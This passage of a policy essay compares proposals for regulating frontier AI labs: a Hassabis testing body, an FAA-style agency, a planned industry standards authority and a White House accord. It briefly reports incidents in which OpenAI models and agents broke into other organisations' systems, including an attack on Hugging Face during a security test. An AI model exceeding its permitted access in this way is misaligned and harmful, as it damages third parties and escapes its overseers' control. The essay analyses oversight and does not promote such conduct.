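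Under the plan, labs would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year and thought labs would volunteer for the prestige of being tested. A lab might submit a model it expects to pass for that reason, but prestige is a weak reason to submit one that might fail.

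The second stage would control products more tightly than FINRA does. FINRA mostly examines firms that are already trading, whereas Hassabis's body would approve or reject each model before it went on sale, as Hollywood's Production Code Administration did with films. It would also be expensive. Hassabis wrote that the money to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale testing would probably have to come mostly from industry (quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

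Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Amodei's plan would give the government the final decision, but the agency would still need to rely on companies. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out many of its checks. It delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would have the same difficulty if the people who best understood a model worked for its developer.

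### How the government dropped out of the plan

The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order on it. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Stan says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

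The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs had discussed a joint body before Amodei published his September essay on slowing development. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the labs would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

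The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents and security breaches, and certify auditors. It would also specify how labs should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not settled whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's testing centre, which some members thought had too few resources. The group was considering prominent people for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

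It matters more that the labs had not said how the authority would enforce its standards or decided who would belong. 李 reports that the labs did not expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. A body that began without Meta would leave out a company that had the money to build frontier models and whose chief executive had opposed new regulation.

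As of early December 2026 there was no confirmed launch, and a claim that the authority had opened in October remained unverified.

| Arrangement | Who has to take part | Who reviews its decisions | What a violator can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Almost every broker that deals with the public | The SEC, then the courts | Money or the right to do business |
| Hassabis's plan, first stage | Nobody | Not settled | No stated penalty |
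| Hassabis's plan, second stage | Developers of frontier models for the US market | Not settled | The right to deploy the model in the US |
| Amodei's federal agency | Developers covered by the law | The courts | The right to release the model |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported in September | Not settled | No government body | No stated penalty |

The authority could still bind labs that chose to join. They could sign a contract letting it inspect and fine them, much as newspapers did with Britain's press regulator. But a lab could leave when its contract ended, and competitors that never signed would not be bound at all. Gatekeepers could discourage labs from leaving. Large customers, for example, could buy only from labs whose auditors the authority had certified.

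### The White House accord, clause by clause

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The one-page accord creates no new body but calls for each company to police itself in four ways, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full. According to CNA (2026), the companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed on the dates in the table.

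| What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check the controls and fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
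| An independent committee of the board to oversee all this | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The first clause is the most useful because it covers training as well as release, and because hacking is a specific failure that outsiders can sometimes detect. But "robust" internal controls are not defined by any standard. One company could run every test it could think of and another only three, and both could call their controls robust.

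The second clause makes the internal team responsible for getting the problems it finds fixed, but does not give it the power to stop a training run. A team that has to persuade managers racing to finish a model is in a weak position. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a newspaper report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers.

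Under the third clause, each company picks its own auditor, as chemical companies do under Responsible Care. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The planned standards authority could help if it certified auditors and gave them a common method. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing.

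Under the fourth clause, bad news goes to directors, who can overrule a chief executive. At Philadelphia Electric, warnings from the nuclear operators' institute had their greatest effect after they reached the board. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, so an independent committee there would have less protection. The December dates also leave little time for auditing, since an auditor hired on 31 December will have had only a month to examine the company when the committees first meet. The companies announced no deadline for a first audit report.

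The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord thus leaves out two members of the Frontier Model Forum, though it includes xAI, which is not a member.

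### Can the Federal Trade Commission enforce a promise?

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company makes it in public. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so it might sue a lab that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. The Cato Institute thinks this possibility gives the accord some force.

The FTC would have to show that the company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. A missing auditor or a committee that never met would be fairly easy to prove. Weak controls would be much harder to prove, because the company could argue that "robust" was a matter of opinion. The FTC would also have to find out about the failure, but the four clauses send the auditor's reports to the board committee and do not require publication. The FTC can demand documents once it opens an investigation.

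Punishment is usually slow as well. A first case of deception generally ends with an order to stop, and large fines come only if the company breaks the order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy, and in 2019 it fined the company $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A lab could also publicly withdraw its promise to follow the accord, after which continuing without an auditor would not deceive anyone.

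The companies face uncertainty too. The Cato Institute points out that the accord does not specify whether a good audit would protect a lab from prosecution or which penalties the government could use, and it worries that officials could punish labs with little justification. The accord's vagueness makes it hard to enforce in court, but could also help the administration use it against a company it disliked.

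### How likely is a binding law?

The threat of federal regulation was weak at the end of 2026. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes", and his vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A White House policy framework proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The director of the government's testing centre resigned in July after three months in the job, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

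Britain was not threatening the labs either. In October its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

Elsewhere, binding rules already existed. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models and fine the makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary body would come too late to prevent these laws, but it could help the labs argue that Congress should override the state ones. Cigarette companies gained that kind of protection in 1965, when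 Congress blocked the states from requiring health warnings in cigarette advertisements.

The executive branch could also act without a new law. In June the government shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which TechCentral took as evidence that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. The Cato Institute calls such use of export controls a de facto market ban. TechCentral presents the labs' support for a standards body as an attempt to prevent another chaotic shutdown. Hassabis's plan therefore had a threat behind it, but a vaguer one than the video-game bill of 1994. Companies cannot know what would satisfy the government if officials keep the rules private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy after leading companies discussed frontier models at the White House in August.

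Trump may still want more control. In October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes planning responses to AI-enabled threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has supervised the organisation the labs want to copy. Another serious incident could also change the politics quickly, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power.

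A threat of federal legislation would also affect the labs unequally. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies again called for tighter rules on 30 November. A company that wants a law has less reason to adopt a code to avoid one. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed new rules, had more reason to fear legislation, but their objections had already helped to stall the draft order. The accord required little of them, which fits Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that a weak threat will produce an undemanding code.

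### Racing for the lead

A stockbroker can usually keep serving customers while following FINRA's rules, but an AI lab that fails a safety test might have to hold back its best model while competitors release theirs. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. FINRA's $57 million fine against Robinhood would be about 0.004 per cent of that value. To restrain a company that size, an AI body would need much larger fines or the power to delay a model's release.

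Competition between labs also makes it harder to copy the nuclear operators' institute, which borrows inspectors from other utilities. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's training methods would learn OpenAI's most valuable secrets. A self-regulatory body for AI would need its own experts and computing power, and would have to compete with the labs for both.

Still, competing labs can show restraint. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own decisions to pause testing and hold back models that fell short of their safety standards. Those pauses followed incidents that embarrassed both companies, so they are weak evidence of how either would respond to a body that warned of a danger before anything went wrong.

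### Harm that nobody can undo

Many of the older self-regulatory bodies learned from mistakes they could correct. The video-game board gave *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* a stricter rating after players found its hidden scenes, and shops stopped selling it. But an AI developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a self-regulatory body could not undo a biological attack by fining the company whose model was used to help plan it.

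How much this matters depends on how likely such harm is. Huang says predictions that AI could destroy humanity are "not grounded on science". Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the case for checks before release holds even if AI could not destroy humanity, as long as a model could cause serious damage before anyone had time to withdraw it.

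### Danger before release

Even a strict test before release would come too late for some risks, because an AI model, unlike a film awaiting a censor's review, can cause harm before it is released. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in OpenAI's own security test. Labs also use their newest models internally to write software and do research, sometimes long before the public sees them.

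Hassabis's plan, with its review up to 30 days before release, does not solve this problem. The accord does better on paper because its controls apply during training. An outside inspector would need access to internal records and tests during the work, as Amodei proposed in calling for evaluators inside each company. The inspector would also need the authority to report a danger to someone who could stop the work.

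### Labs beyond American reach

Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model, wherever its developer is based. The United States could bar an untested Chinese model from its market, but it could not make the developer submit it for testing or stop people elsewhere from using it. If the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, even Americans could download copies. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to AI rather than from technological barriers, so his company may not accept the purpose of such tests.

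The nuclear industry faced a similar problem when a reactor exploded in 1986 at Chernobyl, where the American operators' institute had no authority. Three years later, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another's plants. But American and Soviet power stations did not compete for customers, and their governments were not racing to build a better reactor. OpenAI and DeepSeek would have much more to lose by letting each other's experts review their work.
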